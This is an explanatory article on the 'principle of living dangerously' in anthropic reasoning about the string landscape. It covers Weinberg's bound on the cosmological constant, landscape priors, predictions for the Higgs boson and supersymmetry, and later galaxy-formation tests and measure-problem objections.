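# The "principle of living dangerously" in anthropic reasoning about the string landscape

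## What the principle says and when it follows

The principle of living dangerously is an idea in cosmology and particle physics about the constants of nature. If a constant takes different values in different universes, and observers can exist only where its value is below some limit, then observers should expect to measure a value not far below that limit. This reasoning is anthropic, meaning that it allows for the fact that observations come only from places where observers can exist. The principle applies only to constants that vary and whose variation threatens something observers need. *Predictive Landscapes and New Physics at a TeV*, a 2005 paper by the physicists Arkani-Hamed, Dimopoulos and Kachru, stated the principle and built models of particle physics around it.

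### Weinberg's bound and the string landscape

The argument grew out of a puzzle about the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space, which speeds up the expansion of the universe. Crude estimates from particle physics are about 120 orders of magnitude too large, and no known symmetry reduces them. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg asked how large the constant could be without preventing galaxies from forming.

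As space expands, matter thins out, while the cosmological constant keeps the same density. Once it outweighs matter, the expansion accelerates and gravity can no longer gather matter into new clumps, so galaxies have to form before then. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues give the resulting bound in a compact form. Small ripples in the density of matter start to grow only when matter comes to outweigh radiation, and from then on they grow in proportion to the size of the universe. A ripple of one part in a thousand therefore needs a thousandfold expansion before it can collapse, and by that time the density of matter has dropped by a factor of a thousand cubed. The cosmological constant Λ has to be smaller than what is left:

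Λ ≲ ρ_eq × (δρ/ρ)³

Here ρ_eq is the density of the universe when matter and radiation were equal, and δρ/ρ is the initial size of the ripples. *Anthropic prediction for Lambda and the Q catastrophe* (Garriga and Vilenkin, 2005) gives a limit for our universe of about 500 times the present density of matter. Astronomers found in the late 1990s that the expansion is accelerating, and *Living in the Multiverse* (Weinberg, 2005) gives the observed value as about 2.3 times the present matter density. That is about 200 times below the limit, a small discrepancy compared with 120 orders of magnitude.

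A limit of this kind explains little if the cosmological constant could only have had one value. String theory, a candidate for a single theory of gravity and quantum mechanics, appears to allow a great many. It has extra dimensions curled up too small to see. According to Weinberg, the geometry of these dimensions typically has tens or hundreds of topological features, and fields called fluxes can thread each feature in several ways, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. He cites one estimate of 10^100 to 10^500 vacua, which are stable or long-lived states that each have their own low-energy physics. Physicists call the whole set the landscape, and a constant whose value differs from one vacuum to another a scanning parameter. Quantum tunnelling could make the vacua real by forming bubbles of space in which the constants take new values. Janssen (2026),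 in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, explains this mechanism and stresses that the multiverse is a hypothesis without experimental confirmation.

Even the theoretical basis is unsettled. *Cosmological stasis and the coupled dark sector of the Dark Dimension* (2026) describes the existence of string vacua with a positive cosmological constant as actively debated. After its first worked example, *TASI Lectures on de Sitter Vacua* (2025) presents 21 more explicit candidates, all from a single choice of fluxes. The principle does not depend on string theory, but it does need a landscape with very closely spaced values of the cosmological constant. *Naturalness* (2022), a survey of fine-tuning problems in particle physics, treats this fine scanning as a requirement for any satisfying anthropic argument.

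### From a narrow range to a flat prior

Predicting what observers will see calls for the prior distribution, which is how often each value of a constant occurs across the multiverse, whether or not anyone is there to measure it. Calculating it would take a thorough understanding of the landscape and of how cosmic history fills it, which Arkani-Hamed and colleagues call "a difficult task at best". They avoid the calculation by arguing that the range of values that permit observers is tiny compared with the full range over which the constant varies, so a smooth prior is nearly flat there, whatever its overall shape. A typical observer then measures a typical value in the allowed range. For the cosmological constant, such a value is of the order of the largest that still lets galaxies form. They conclude more generally that we live "dangerously close to the edge" of losing some fragile feature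 of the world, such as galaxies or atoms.

Garriga and Vilenkin put the interval at between 10^-60 and 10^-120 of the full range for the cosmological constant, depending on which energy scale sets that range.

A narrow range does not by itself guarantee a flat prior, though. A prior that varied as some power of the cosmological constant would keep the same shape at every scale around zero, so it would never look flat. Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg reply in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant* (1997) that such a prior would have to vanish or blow up exactly at zero, and that nothing known in fundamental physics makes zero a special value for the constant. They compare it to the temperature of Antarctic ice. The distribution of temperatures has to vanish at absolute zero and at the melting point, but nobody would expect it to do anything unusual at zero degrees Fahrenheit.

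The reply is a good one for the cosmological constant, but a flat prior for any other constant needs its own argument. Garriga and Vilenkin discuss the counterexample of the self-coupling of the field that drives inflation, the early burst of cosmic expansion. Smaller values of that coupling produce more expansion and so more volume, which makes zero a rather special value.

### How near is near

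A flat prior puts half of all observers below half the limit. Half the limit is near the "edge" on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten. The conceivable values of the cosmological constant span some 120 such steps, and half the limit is within a third of a step of the boundary. On a linear scale, it is the middle of the range, and "edge" seems the wrong word.

The literature has not always distinguished these two senses. Hall and Nomura (2007), in *Evidence for the Multiverse in the Standard Model and Beyond*, treat the cosmological constant as a typical point in a small allowed region, and expect a value very close to a boundary only when the distribution rises steeply towards it. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life* (2011) likewise defines the principle in terms of a rapidly rising or falling prior. Aguirre, in *On making predictions in a multiverse*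 (2005), removes most of the conflict by counting universes per logarithmic interval. A distribution that is flat in the constant then rises in proportion to it, because each factor of ten covers a range ten times as wide as the one below. If the count instead falls as the constant increases, observers should find themselves near the lower edge of the allowed range.

Bousso, Hall and Nomura (2009), in *Multiverse Understanding of Cosmological Coincidences*, give the general form. The distribution f(x) of observed values of a parameter x, per logarithmic interval, is the prior multiplied by the anthropic weight, which is the relative number of observers in universes where the parameter has that value:

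f(x) = prior(x) × weight(x)

In the simplest case the weight drops abruptly to zero at a catastrophic boundary x_b, beyond which something observers need disappears. Below the boundary, let f(x) grow as x^p. Bousso and colleagues call the exponent p the multiverse force, since it measures how strongly the distribution pushes observers towards the boundary. A distribution flat in x has p = 1. Adding up f(x) from zero shows that a fraction (x/x_b)^p of observers measure a value below x. Turned round, the value x_v that has a fraction v of observers farther from the boundary is

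x_v / x_b = v^(1/p)

and v = 0.5 gives the median. The force makes a large difference:

| Force p | Median, as a share of the limit | Range holding the middle 68% of observers | Observers within a factor of ten of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.54 to 0.94 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.16 to 0.84 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.17 | 21% |

With p = 0.1 the distribution still rises towards the boundary, but half of all observers see a value at least a thousand times below it. At p = 0 every factor of ten holds the same number of observers. If the allowed values ran over 120 factors of ten, only one observer in 120 would see a value in the one next to the boundary, and if they ran down to zero there would be no median. The boundary would still exclude larger values, but it would no longer help predict how far below it the observed value lies.

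We can also use the formula to infer the force from a measured constant. Suppose we measured a constant at a tenth of its limit. A force of 0.3 would put us at the median, and forces between about 0.08 and 0.8 would keep us within one standard deviation of it. A flat prior would make the result only mildly surprising. This inference is useful because physicists can usually calculate the limit from known physics but can hardly ever calculate the force.

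### The friendly neighbourhood

Weinberg's limit assumes a universe that matches ours in everything except the cosmological constant. If the initial density fluctuations were twice as large, galaxies would form earlier, when matter is denser, and the limit would be eight times as high.

The same weakness affects the other boundary that Arkani-Hamed and colleagues use, the atomic principle. This boundary limits the weak scale, the energy of about 100 GeV that the Higgs field sets and to which the masses of quarks and electrons are proportional. Increasing the weak scale makes the neutron heavier relative to the proton, until every nucleus heavier than ordinary hydrogen becomes unstable. Decreasing it eventually makes the neutron lighter than the proton, and hydrogen disappears. Both hydrogen and heavier nuclei can exist only if the weak scale is within a factor of a few of its measured value.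 But each particle's mass also depends on a dimensionless number, its Yukawa coupling to the Higgs field. If those couplings vary too, smaller couplings can make up for a larger weak scale, and the limit no longer holds. In *Random Polynomials and the Friendly Landscape* (2005), Distler and Varadarajan make the general point that if all the couplings vary appreciably, the anthropic bounds become much weaker or vanish.

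Arkani-Hamed and colleagues therefore propose that we live in a "friendly neighbourhood" of the landscape, where the cosmological constant and the Higgs mass take finely spaced values across the vacua while the dimensionless couplings barely change. Their model has N fields, each of which can settle independently into either of two states. This gives 2^N vacua, so about 400 fields are enough for 10^120. Each field adds a small amount to each coupling, depending on its state, so the total behaves like the number of heads in N coin tosses. The average grows in proportion to N but the scatter only in proportion to √N, so the relative variation is about 1/√N. For 400 tosses, the average is 200 heads and the typical scatter is 10, or 5% of the average. The dimensionless couplings in the model vary by about the same proportion, or less.

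By this arithmetic, the cosmological constant should also stay near its average, so no vacuum would come close to the small value we see unless that average is zero. If it is, the vacua scatter around zero so densely that the nearest one is roughly 2^-N away. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues checked this by drawing 15 random contributions and listing all 32,768 possible sums; the smallest was around 2^-15, as the statistics predict.

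In versions with supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that pairs each particle with a partner, an additional discrete symmetry can set the average to zero. Without supersymmetry, this requires an accident with a probability of about 1/√N, a few percent. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues argue that this accident must have happened in any vacuum with significant low-energy physics. If the cosmological constant did not scan, space in every vacuum would be curved at nearly the fundamental scale, and if the Higgs mass did not scan, there would be no Higgs field at low energies. Their predictions for the Higgs boson and for supersymmetry start from this neighbourhood.

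Models of friendly landscapes are easy to build, but nobody has shown that string theory puts us in one. The stated motivation for thinking we live in one comes entirely from data, through the success of Weinberg's prediction. This is somewhat circular, because the prediction assumes that only the cosmological constant varies, and the friendly neighbourhood is what justifies that assumption. The best-studied family of string vacua when the model was proposed behaved differently from it, and Weinberg doubted that a theory of independent fields could represent the choices of flux in string theory. Two decades later, *Landscapes at Colliders* (2025) still has to assume a local neighbourhood of this type, and warns against drawing general lessons from it about string vacua.

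### The conditions

The principle follows only if one constant varies across the landscape over a range much wider than observers can tolerate, while the constants that could compensate for it stay fixed.

The principle also needs a sharp boundary, and the limit on the cosmological constant is less sharp than the simple formula suggests. Galaxies barely form at the limit of 500 times the matter density, so most galaxies are in universes well below it. With a flat prior, a sharp cutoff at 500 would put the median at 250, but when Weinberg weighted values by the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies, the median was 13.3. The limit also depends on when the earliest galaxies formed, and grows as the cube of one plus the redshift. *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle* (2007) notes that Weinberg took the earliest galaxies to have formed at redshift 4.5,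 and that astronomers later found dwarf galaxies at about redshift 10. This raises the limit eightfold, yet a few early dwarfs hardly change what a typical observer sees. Martel and colleagues had already recommended comparing the observed value with the density of matter when typical galaxies formed.

The principle follows only if the prior probability per logarithmic interval rises towards the boundary. Aguirre describes a case in which this probability is flat throughout the allowed range and very high far beyond it. Anthropic selection would then explain why we do not observe the enormous values that most universes have, but we would still have no reason to expect to be near the edge.

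The last requirement is that we are typical observers. Aguirre splits this into two assumptions. The first is that the calculation's proxy for observers, usually galaxies, represents us, and the second is that we have not had bad luck. Ordinary experiments can be repeated to guard against bad luck, but we have only one cosmological constant to measure. Under a flat prior with a sharp limit, one observer in ten sees a value below a tenth of the limit, and we could be among them.

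## Predictions for the Higgs boson and supersymmetry

Most of the principle's predictions concern a second fine-tuning problem, the smallness of the weak scale. This scale is about 17 orders of magnitude below the Planck scale, the energy at which gravity becomes strong. The mass of the Higgs boson is sensitive to every heavier particle, and keeping it small takes a cancellation that *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980–2000* (Dimopoulos 2026) puts at roughly one part in 10^34. For decades many physicists expected supersymmetry to make this cancellation unnecessary, but searches at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) have found none of the partner particles, or superpartners, that it predicts. If the Higgs mass varies from vacuum to vacuum, no mechanism is needed to keep it small, because the cancellation happens by chance in a few vacua and observers live only in those. The principle adds that the cancellation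 should be barely precise enough for observers to exist.

### A Higgs field close to instability

The Higgs field φ has a potential energy

V = m²|φ|² + λ|φ|⁴

If the mass parameter m² is negative, the Higgs field has its lowest energy at a non-zero value, which sets the weak scale. The quartic coupling λ must be positive to stop the field from growing without limit. It also sets the mass of the Higgs boson, at about 350√λ GeV. But λ varies with energy, and the top quark, the heaviest known particle, drives it down at high energies.

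Arkani-Hamed and colleagues wanted a boundary as sharp as Weinberg's, between universes with structure and empty ones. In their model, λ is negative at the highest energies and becomes positive only below a crossing scale exponentially smaller than the Planck scale. Only m² and the cosmological constant vary between vacua. Structure can form only if m² lies between zero and roughly minus the square of the crossing scale. If m² is positive, reactions in the early universe turn nearly all protons and neutrons into lighter particles, leaving nothing to form galaxies. If m² is below the lower limit, the potential has no minimum at low energies, and the field rolls towards the Planck scale.

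A prior flat in m² puts 99% of observers within a factor of ten of the largest allowed |m|. The coupling λ is zero at the crossing scale and can grow only over this factor of ten in energy, so the Higgs boson has to be light. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues considered a 115 GeV Higgs boson and a 183 GeV top quark, at the upper end of what experiments then allowed. Even in this case, λ reached zero only at 10 to 100 TeV, which they called "uncomfortably high". To lower the crossing scale, they added new fermions that get their mass only from the Higgs field, one of which could be dark matter.

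The model's sharpest prediction has failed. The LHC found a Higgs boson of 125 GeV but no such fermions. Without them, the measured masses put the crossing scale at around 10^10 GeV or higher, at least eight orders of magnitude above the weak scale.

A negative λ at high energies is less of a threat than it sounds, because the vacuum can take a very long time to decay. In 2006 Feldstein, Hall and Watari, in *Landscape Predictions for the Higgs Boson and Top Quark Masses*, used this decay as the boundary. They added no new particles and let λ scan as well. Decay starts when quantum tunnelling creates a bubble in which the field has some huge value M. The rate per unit volume is about

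Γ(M) ≈ M⁴ exp(−8π² / 3|λ(M)|)

and the share of space that survives to time t is about exp(−Γt⁴). For M near the Planck scale and t of ten billion years, that share collapses once λ falls below about −0.047. The exponential makes this a very sharp edge: reducing the size of λ by a tenth slows the decay by a factor of more than 10^26.

If the prior favours low values of λ, most observers should see a Higgs mass just above the edge. For a top quark mass of 171 GeV, Feldstein and colleagues put the edge at 106 GeV, with a theoretical uncertainty of 6 GeV. The predicted range extends about 25/p GeV above that, where p measures how steeply the prior rises towards the edge. They wanted p to be at least 3 for a reasonably precise prediction.

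Their formula adds 3 GeV for every extra GeV of top mass. The current value of about 172.5 GeV moves the edge to about 110 GeV, which is 15 GeV below the measured Higgs mass. A p of 1.7 would make this gap an ordinary fluctuation. With an exponential prior, about one observer in six would see a gap that large at p = 3, and about one in 400 at p = 10. The measurement therefore allows a weak push towards the edge but rules out the strong one that would have made the prediction precise.

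Letting the top quark's coupling scan as well helps less than the predicted masses suggest. When λ is at its lowest allowed value near the Planck scale, only one value of the top coupling keeps λ from dipping below the edge at some other energy. This gives a top quark of 176 GeV and a Higgs boson of 121 GeV, each within 5 GeV of the measured mass. But the two masses are linked, and a top quark 3.5 GeV lighter than predicted, as the measured one is, should come with a Higgs boson about 10 GeV lighter than predicted. The measured Higgs boson is 4 GeV heavier. Feldstein and colleagues also say that the top mass counts as a success only if p is at least 20, which would keep the Higgs mass within little more than 1 GeV of the edge. With p = 1.7, the expected top mass could be 27 GeV below 176 GeV, so the agreement with the measured top mass is weak evidence.

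The high-temperature version of the argument predicts the Higgs mass more accurately. If inflation left the universe hotter than about 10^12 GeV, heat could also have triggered vacuum decay, which raises the predicted Higgs mass to about 117 GeV. Correcting for the top mass gives roughly 121 GeV, and the measured value is within the theoretical uncertainty. However, the top-quark prediction is worse, because at such temperatures a steep prior would push the top mass well above the observed value.

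Physicists often describe the measured Higgs mass as nearly critical, usually meaning that it is close to the boundary between a stable vacuum and a long-lived one. Standard calculations with the measured masses find that λ turns slightly negative at high energies and that the vacuum would last far longer than the present age of the universe. A Higgs boson a few GeV heavier, or a slightly lighter top quark, would make the vacuum completely stable, but this would make no difference to observers. The measured masses are farther from the boundary beyond which the vacuum would already have decayed. These calculations assume that no new particles alter λ below the energies where it turns negative.

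Other explanations of the Higgs mass do not depend on observers. Feldstein and colleagues mention an earlier prediction that assumed two vacua of equal energy, with the Higgs field near the Planck scale in the second. Equal energies put the Higgs mass on the line of complete stability, which is closer to the measured value than the edge in their own prediction. Another earlier proposal assumed that two phases coexist, which leads to a vacuum on the border of decaying too fast. The measured value could also be a coincidence.

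### Superpartners at the edge of symmetry breaking

Supersymmetric models also have a boundary between a zero and a nonzero Higgs field. The superpartners must be heavier than the known particles, and their typical mass M_S measures how strongly supersymmetry is broken. In most of these models, the Higgs mass parameter is positive at the Planck scale and falls slowly at lower energies. It would pass through zero at a critical scale Q_c, but it stops changing at M_S. If M_S is above Q_c, the parameter never turns negative and the Higgs field stays at zero. If M_S is well below Q_c, the Z particle should be about as heavy as the superpartners.

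LEP, the collider that preceded the LHC, had already ruled out most of the second possibility by finding no superpartners. Only a thin strip of models remained, with M_S just below Q_c. In *Living Dangerously with Low-Energy Supersymmetry* (2006), Giudice and Rattazzi argued that observers should expect to find themselves in this strip. They let M_S vary among vacua, kept Q_c fixed, and required a non-zero Higgs field, since without one almost no protons and neutrons would survive the early universe. Their prior assumed that the number of vacua with superpartners lighter than M_S grows as M_S^n. Simple models gave n between 2 and 6, with 6 the most generic.

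Here n acts as the multiverse force. If L = ln(Q_c/M_S) is the logarithmic separation of the two scales, a fraction e^(−nL) of observers see a separation greater than L, and the mean separation is 1/n. The Higgs mass parameter is zero at Q_c and grows in proportion to L. It grows slowly, because the change comes from quantum corrections, mostly those of the top quark and its partner. That makes the Z particle lighter than the superpartners:

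m_Z²/M_S² ≈ 0.15 × (114 GeV/m_h)² × L

Replacing L by its mean, 1/n, gives the average ratio. For n = 3 and the measured Higgs mass m_h of 125 GeV, this ratio is 0.042, which corresponds to superpartners at about 450 GeV. Giudice and Rattazzi concluded that LEP should have missed supersymmetry but that the LHC should detect it.

LHC searches now exclude top squarks (the partners of the top quark) up to a little over 1 TeV in the standard scenarios, and gluinos (the partners of the gluons, which carry the strong force) up to about 2 TeV. How strongly these limits weigh against the prediction depends on the tail of the distribution. Superpartners heavier than 1.2 TeV require L to be below 0.046, which is true for 13% of observers if n = 3 and 24% if n = 6. For a limit of 2 TeV, the figures are 5% and 10%. Giudice and Rattazzi had warned that the spread of the ratio is as large as its average.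 The evidence counts against their prediction but does not refute it.

Apart from the LHC results, the prediction was also fragile because the same boundary leads to different predictions depending on what else scans and what else observers need. If Q_c is far above 1 TeV, M_S alone scans, and observers need atoms as well as a Higgs field, then most observers see superpartners about as light as the Z particle for n below 2, and superpartners too heavy for any collider to produce for n above 2. The modest gap between the superpartner and Z masses returns only if the scale of the strong nuclear force scans too.

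### How close the weak scale is to the limits of atoms

Hall and Nomura worked out how much room the atomic principle leaves for the weak scale. Two effects make the neutron and proton differ in mass. The down quark is heavier than the up quark, which adds 2.26 MeV to the neutron, and the proton's electric charge adds 0.97 MeV to the proton. Only the first scales with the weak scale, as does the electron's mass of 0.51 MeV. If x is the weak scale relative to ours and the other constants stay fixed, the neutron outweighs a proton and an electron together by

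1.75x − 0.97 MeV

In our universe the margin is 0.78 MeV. It vanishes at x = 0.55, and at lower x hydrogen turns into neutrons. At x of about 5 it reaches 8 MeV, the typical binding energy per particle in a nucleus, and neutrons decay even inside nuclei. The deuteron, a proton bound to a neutron, falls apart at a lower x of about 2, though estimates range from 1.4 to 2.7. Without deuterons no nuclei would form in the Big Bang, and stars could burn only through an exotic reaction of three protons. Whether the allowed range ends at 2 or at 5 depends on whether observers could exist without ordinary stars.

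If the couplings of the up and down quarks vary instead, the neutron boundary is even closer, requiring a change of only about 13%. Hall and Nomura estimate that simple theories of quark and electron masses would put us this close to the nuclear boundaries with a probability of at most 0.1% to 1%. They argue that observer selection largely removes the coincidence, even with a fairly flat prior. All the masses involved were already known, so this is an explanation rather than a prediction, and it would no longer be convincing if a symmetry fixed the ratios. They mention as one candidate a 1:2:1 ratio of the up quark, down quark and electron couplings at very high energies, which would agree with the data.

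The weak scale fits the principle less well. If the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, remains valid up to very high energies, the natural prior is flat in the square of the weak scale, so most observers should see a value closer to the upper limit than the lower one. Our value is closer to the lower limit. If the limits are 0.55 and 5 times the observed value, only about 3% of observers would see a weak scale as small as ours or smaller. If the deuteron sets the upper limit at twice the observed value, the share is about 19%.

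A more basic objection is that observers may not need a small weak scale. In 2006 Harnik, Kribs and Perez described a "weakless universe", in which the Higgs field is near the Planck scale. According to Feldstein and colleagues, the electron and the three lightest quarks keep suitable masses there because their couplings to the Higgs field are below 10^-20. Giudice and Rattazzi note that the upper limit on the weak scale disappears if some features of cosmology are changed as well.

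Feldstein and colleagues reply that four such tiny couplings may be very improbable, and that a small weak scale may be the most probable way to keep all four particles light. This reply depends on the prior for the couplings. If each coupling has a flat prior between 0 and 1, the probability that all four are below 10^-20 is 10^-80. A weak scale as small as ours has a probability of about 10^-32, and our own small couplings contribute perhaps another factor of 10^-20, so universes like ours would be far more common than weakless ones. If instead every factor of ten in a coupling is equally likely, down to the tiny values required, small couplings are not very improbable and weakless universes would be far more common. In a friendly neighbourhood the couplings do not scan, so the question does not arise.

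### Light or heavy superpartners

One research programme still derives collider predictions from the atomic principle. In *A string landscape guide to soft SUSY breaking terms*, Baer, Barger and colleagues (2020) let the superpartners' mass parameters vary between vacua, with a power-law prior that favours large values. They set the boundary at a weak scale four times ours and discard every vacuum whose parameters produce a larger one. They also discard vacua in which the Higgs field stays at zero or the symmetry behind electric charge is broken. The superpartners should then be about as heavy as these conditions permit.

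The resulting predictions are a Higgs mass near 125 GeV, gluinos at 4 ± 2 TeV and the lighter top squark at 2 ± 1 TeV. The partners of the Higgs boson, called higgsinos, should be at only 100 to 350 GeV. The Higgs mass was already known, and the gluino and squark ranges are mostly above the current limits, so the LHC's failure to find superpartners is consistent with the model but only a weak test of it. A search for light higgsinos would be a stronger test, but they would be hard to see because their masses differ by only 3 to 5 GeV and their decays release little visible energy.

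*String phenomenology from the landscape* (Baer, Barger and colleagues, October 2026) applies the principle to the A-terms, which couple the Higgs field to pairs of superpartners. It keeps the requirement that the weak scale be between half and four times ours. Large negative A-terms raise the Higgs mass to about 125 GeV and also reduce the top squarks' effect on the weak scale. In one worked example, this happens when the A-term is about −1.6 times the common mass of the scalar superpartners. Just beyond this favoured region, at −2 times that mass, a top-squark field becomes unstable and the vacuum no longer conserves electric charge.

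The 2005 paper had counted supersymmetric vacua too, and found that most have very heavy superpartners. Suppose that k fields break supersymmetry, each by a complex amount with a flat prior near zero. The number of vacua with superpartners lighter than some mass M then grows as M^(2k), just as the area of a circle grows as the square of its radius when k = 1. Heavier superpartners make a small Higgs mass less likely, by a factor of m_h²/M². The number of vacua that have both is therefore proportional to

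M^(2k) × m_h²/M² ∝ M^(2k−2)

With two fields, making the superpartners ten times heavier multiplies the number of suitable vacua by 100. This is one route to Split Supersymmetry, a 2004 proposal that Dimopoulos describes as giving up the naturalness of the Higgs mass while keeping a dark-matter candidate. The scalar superpartners are far too heavy for colliders to produce, and only some of the fermions are light. Failure to find those fermions is weak evidence against the proposal, since Arkani-Hamed and colleagues admitted that nothing in the theory requires them to be near the weak scale.

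The two counts differ over whether anything can cancel the effect of heavy superpartners on the weak scale, which is the sum of several large terms, including one from the higgsino mass parameter μ. In the 2005 paper's models, μ scans finely, so some vacua have the right μ to leave a small weak scale however heavy the superpartners are. The penalty factor m_h²/M² accounts for the rarity of these vacua, but a steep prior compensates for it. Baer and colleagues assume that a separate mechanism fixes μ near the weak scale. Heavy superpartners then raise the weak scale, and the atomic principle excludes those vacua entirely.

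However, fixing μ does not quite justify removing all of these vacua. In the model of Baer and colleagues, the other mass parameters scan independently, so two large ones could cancel by accident and leave a weak scale that permits atoms. Their cut discards such vacua because it limits the size of each term as well as the total. Counting them would restore the penalty factor, and for any prior steeper than the single-field case, heavy superpartners could again be more probable.

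## The cosmological constant and the main objections

The cosmological constant is the principle's best case because an independent argument supports the flat prior. It is also the hardest test because astronomers can calculate how galaxies would form in universes with a different constant. Garriga and Vilenkin point out that most observers live well below Weinberg's limit, where galaxies are plentiful, so the prediction depends on how quickly observers become rarer as the constant increases.

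### How slowly star formation declines

Early calculations took the number of observers to be proportional to the matter in haloes, the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form. Sudoh, Totani and colleagues (2016) showed in *Testing anthropic reasoning for the cosmological constant* that the fraction of observers who measure a constant as low as ours depends strongly on the smallest halo counted. The fraction is 3.4% if only haloes at least about as heavy as the Milky Way's count. It drops to 0.58% if haloes a thousand times lighter count too, because small haloes form early, before even a large cosmological constant can stop them. Leaving out small haloes was hard to justify, since small galaxies also contain stars.

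Sudoh and colleagues replaced this cut-off with a model of galaxy formation in which haloes merge, gas cools, and supernovae blow gas out of small haloes, leaving them with few stars. They fitted the model to observed galaxies, varied only the cosmological constant, and assumed that the number of observers is proportional to the mass of stars 15 billion years after the Big Bang. With a flat prior, the median was 11 times the observed value, and 6.7% of observers would see a value as low as ours. That share rises to 9% if observers need galaxies at least as rich in heavy elements as the Sun.

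In *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024) got a much worse result for the anthropic prediction. They used a simpler analytic model, but followed star formation into the infinite future and for cosmological constants up to 100,000 times ours. The median observer would measure a constant 539 times ours, and only 0.5% of observers would measure one as low as ours. The median corresponds to an energy density about 1,240 times the present density of matter, more than twice Weinberg's original limit.

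Star formation declines slowly as the cosmological constant increases. In this model, our universe eventually turns 23% of its ordinary matter into stars. The share peaks at 27% when the constant is a tenth of ours, and falls below 5% only when it is more than 100 times ours. A large constant stops haloes from growing, but the haloes that do form are dense, so their gas cools quickly and forms stars efficiently. Under a flat prior, a hundred times as many universes have values up to 100 times ours as have values up to ours. Each of them makes at least a fifth as many stars as our universe. These figures alone limit the chance of a value as low as ours to about 5%. The anthropic boundary is gradual, and our universe lies farther from it than the principle predicts.

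Sorini and colleagues compare their result with two sets of full simulations, by Oh and colleagues (2022) and Barnes and colleagues (2018). All four calculations assume a flat prior and give equal weight to equal amounts of matter:

| Calculation | Median, as a multiple of the observed value | Observers who see our value or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | 8 | 12.9% |
| Sudoh and colleagues | 11 | 6.7% |
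| Barnes and colleagues | 45 to 59 | 1.9% to 2.5% |
| Sorini and colleagues | 539 | 0.5% |

At 13%, our value would be unremarkable. At 0.5%, it would be a good reason to reject the assumptions behind the calculation.

Sorini and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Sudoh and colleagues because Sudoh and colleagues stop counting at 15 billion years, before most stars have formed in universes with a large constant. This is unlikely to be the main reason. When Sorini and colleagues stopped their own count at 20.7 billion years, the chance rose only to 0.7%, and moving the cut-off between 10 and 20 billion years made little difference to Sudoh and colleagues' result. The disagreement is more likely about how many stars form in small, dense haloes. Sorini and colleagues also do not explicitly model the jets from giant black holes, which may suppress late star formation and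 bring the prediction closer to our value. A follow-up, *Modelling the expulsion of baryons from haloes* (2026), models the gas that stars drive out of haloes when the cosmological constant varies, but the effect of black holes remains an open question.

### When several constants vary

Sorini and colleagues conclude that either the anthropic approach fails here or other constants vary too. Letting others vary can easily make things worse. Let Q be the size of the initial density fluctuations, about 10^-5 in our universe. The limit on the cosmological constant grows as Q³. Suppose also that Q is proportional to the square root of a coupling with a flat prior, as in simple models of inflation. The prior for Q is then proportional to Q, and the number of observers to

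Q³ × Q dQ = Q⁴ dQ

The probability per factor of ten in Q, the amplitude of the primordial density fluctuations, grows as Q⁵. Garriga and Vilenkin put the largest Q that observers can tolerate at about 10^-4, which would be 100,000 times as probable as the value we see. A larger Q allows a larger cosmological constant, and vice versa, so the probability favors increasing both together.

Garriga and Vilenkin reply that this coupling does not have a flat prior. But smaller couplings produce exponentially more volume, and in simple models this makes a Q of 10^-6 many orders of magnitude more probable than the value we observe. To avoid this second failure, they suggest that the fluctuations came from a field other than the one that drove inflation.

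Their other reply is better. The distribution splits into one factor for Q and another for the ratio

y = Λ / (ρ_m σ³)

where ρ_m is the density of matter and σ, which is proportional to Q, is the size of the fluctuations on the scale of galaxies. Whatever happens to Q, 95% of observers should find y between 0.043 and 16, and we do. Runaway therefore ruins the separate predictions for Q and the cosmological constant but not the prediction for their ratio. That range assumes that observers live only in giant galaxies, however, so the doubts about small haloes apply to it too.

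Bousso and colleagues try to save the separate predictions by adding a second boundary. Dense haloes can withstand a large cosmological constant, Λ, so the first boundary is an upper limit on Λ proportional to ρ, the typical density of newly formed haloes. The second is a lower limit on ρ, below which gas is too thin to cool and form galaxies. If the distribution is proportional to ρ^a Λ^b, then along the first boundary, where Λ is proportional to ρ, the distribution is proportional to ρ^(a+b). Runaway happens if a + b is positive. If a + b is negative and b is positive, most observers are near the point where the two boundaries cross.

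The observed cosmological constant is only a factor of 2.1 below its value at the crossing point. This apparent success is partly a coincidence, because our haloes are 40 times denser than the minimum, and for haloes that dense the limit on the constant is 139 times the observed value. Distances like these suggest a weak multiverse force on the cosmological constant, between about 0.04 and 0.37, whereas a flat prior gives 1.

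Bousso and colleagues add more constants in the same way. With one boundary, observers typically appear 11 billion years after their galaxy forms, close to the actual 10.1 billion. Another boundary gives a Q about 120 times too large, and even this result requires assuming that observers cannot exist if background radiation cools the gas in young galaxies. They do not explain why that would be so. They concede that runaway could return if the ratio of ordinary matter to radiation also varies. Their method shows how a landscape could avoid runaway, but each new constant needs both a new boundary and a prior that rises in the right direction.

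### The measure problem

The weak force that Bousso and colleagues infer is hard to reconcile with a flat prior unless we count observers differently. In many models, inflation always continues somewhere and keeps producing new universes. Every kind of universe then appears infinitely often, so the fraction of observers who see a given value is infinity divided by infinity. Physicists have to impose a cut-off to get an answer, but they haven't agreed on which one to use. Garriga and Vilenkin explain that the choice matters because the total volume grows exponentially, so a large part of it is always new and close to the cut-off.

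One proposal, the causal patch, counts only observers within a single cosmic horizon, the region from which signals can ever reach a given observer. Accelerating expansion carries other galaxies out of this region, so few of the observers who appear after the cosmological constant Λ dominates the expansion are counted. Before then, the mass inside the region is proportional to 1/√Λ. A universe with four times our Λ therefore contributes half as many observers, which lowers the force from 1 to 1/2. If the prior also favours observers who take a long time to appear, the force is weaker still, and Bousso and colleagues can match all their observed distances.

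Barnes and colleagues applied different measures to the same simulated galaxies, with the same flat prior on the cosmological constant. When they counted by mass, about 2% of observers saw a value as low as ours, which makes our value surprisingly low. With the causal patch measure, between 86% and 93% did, which makes it somewhat high.

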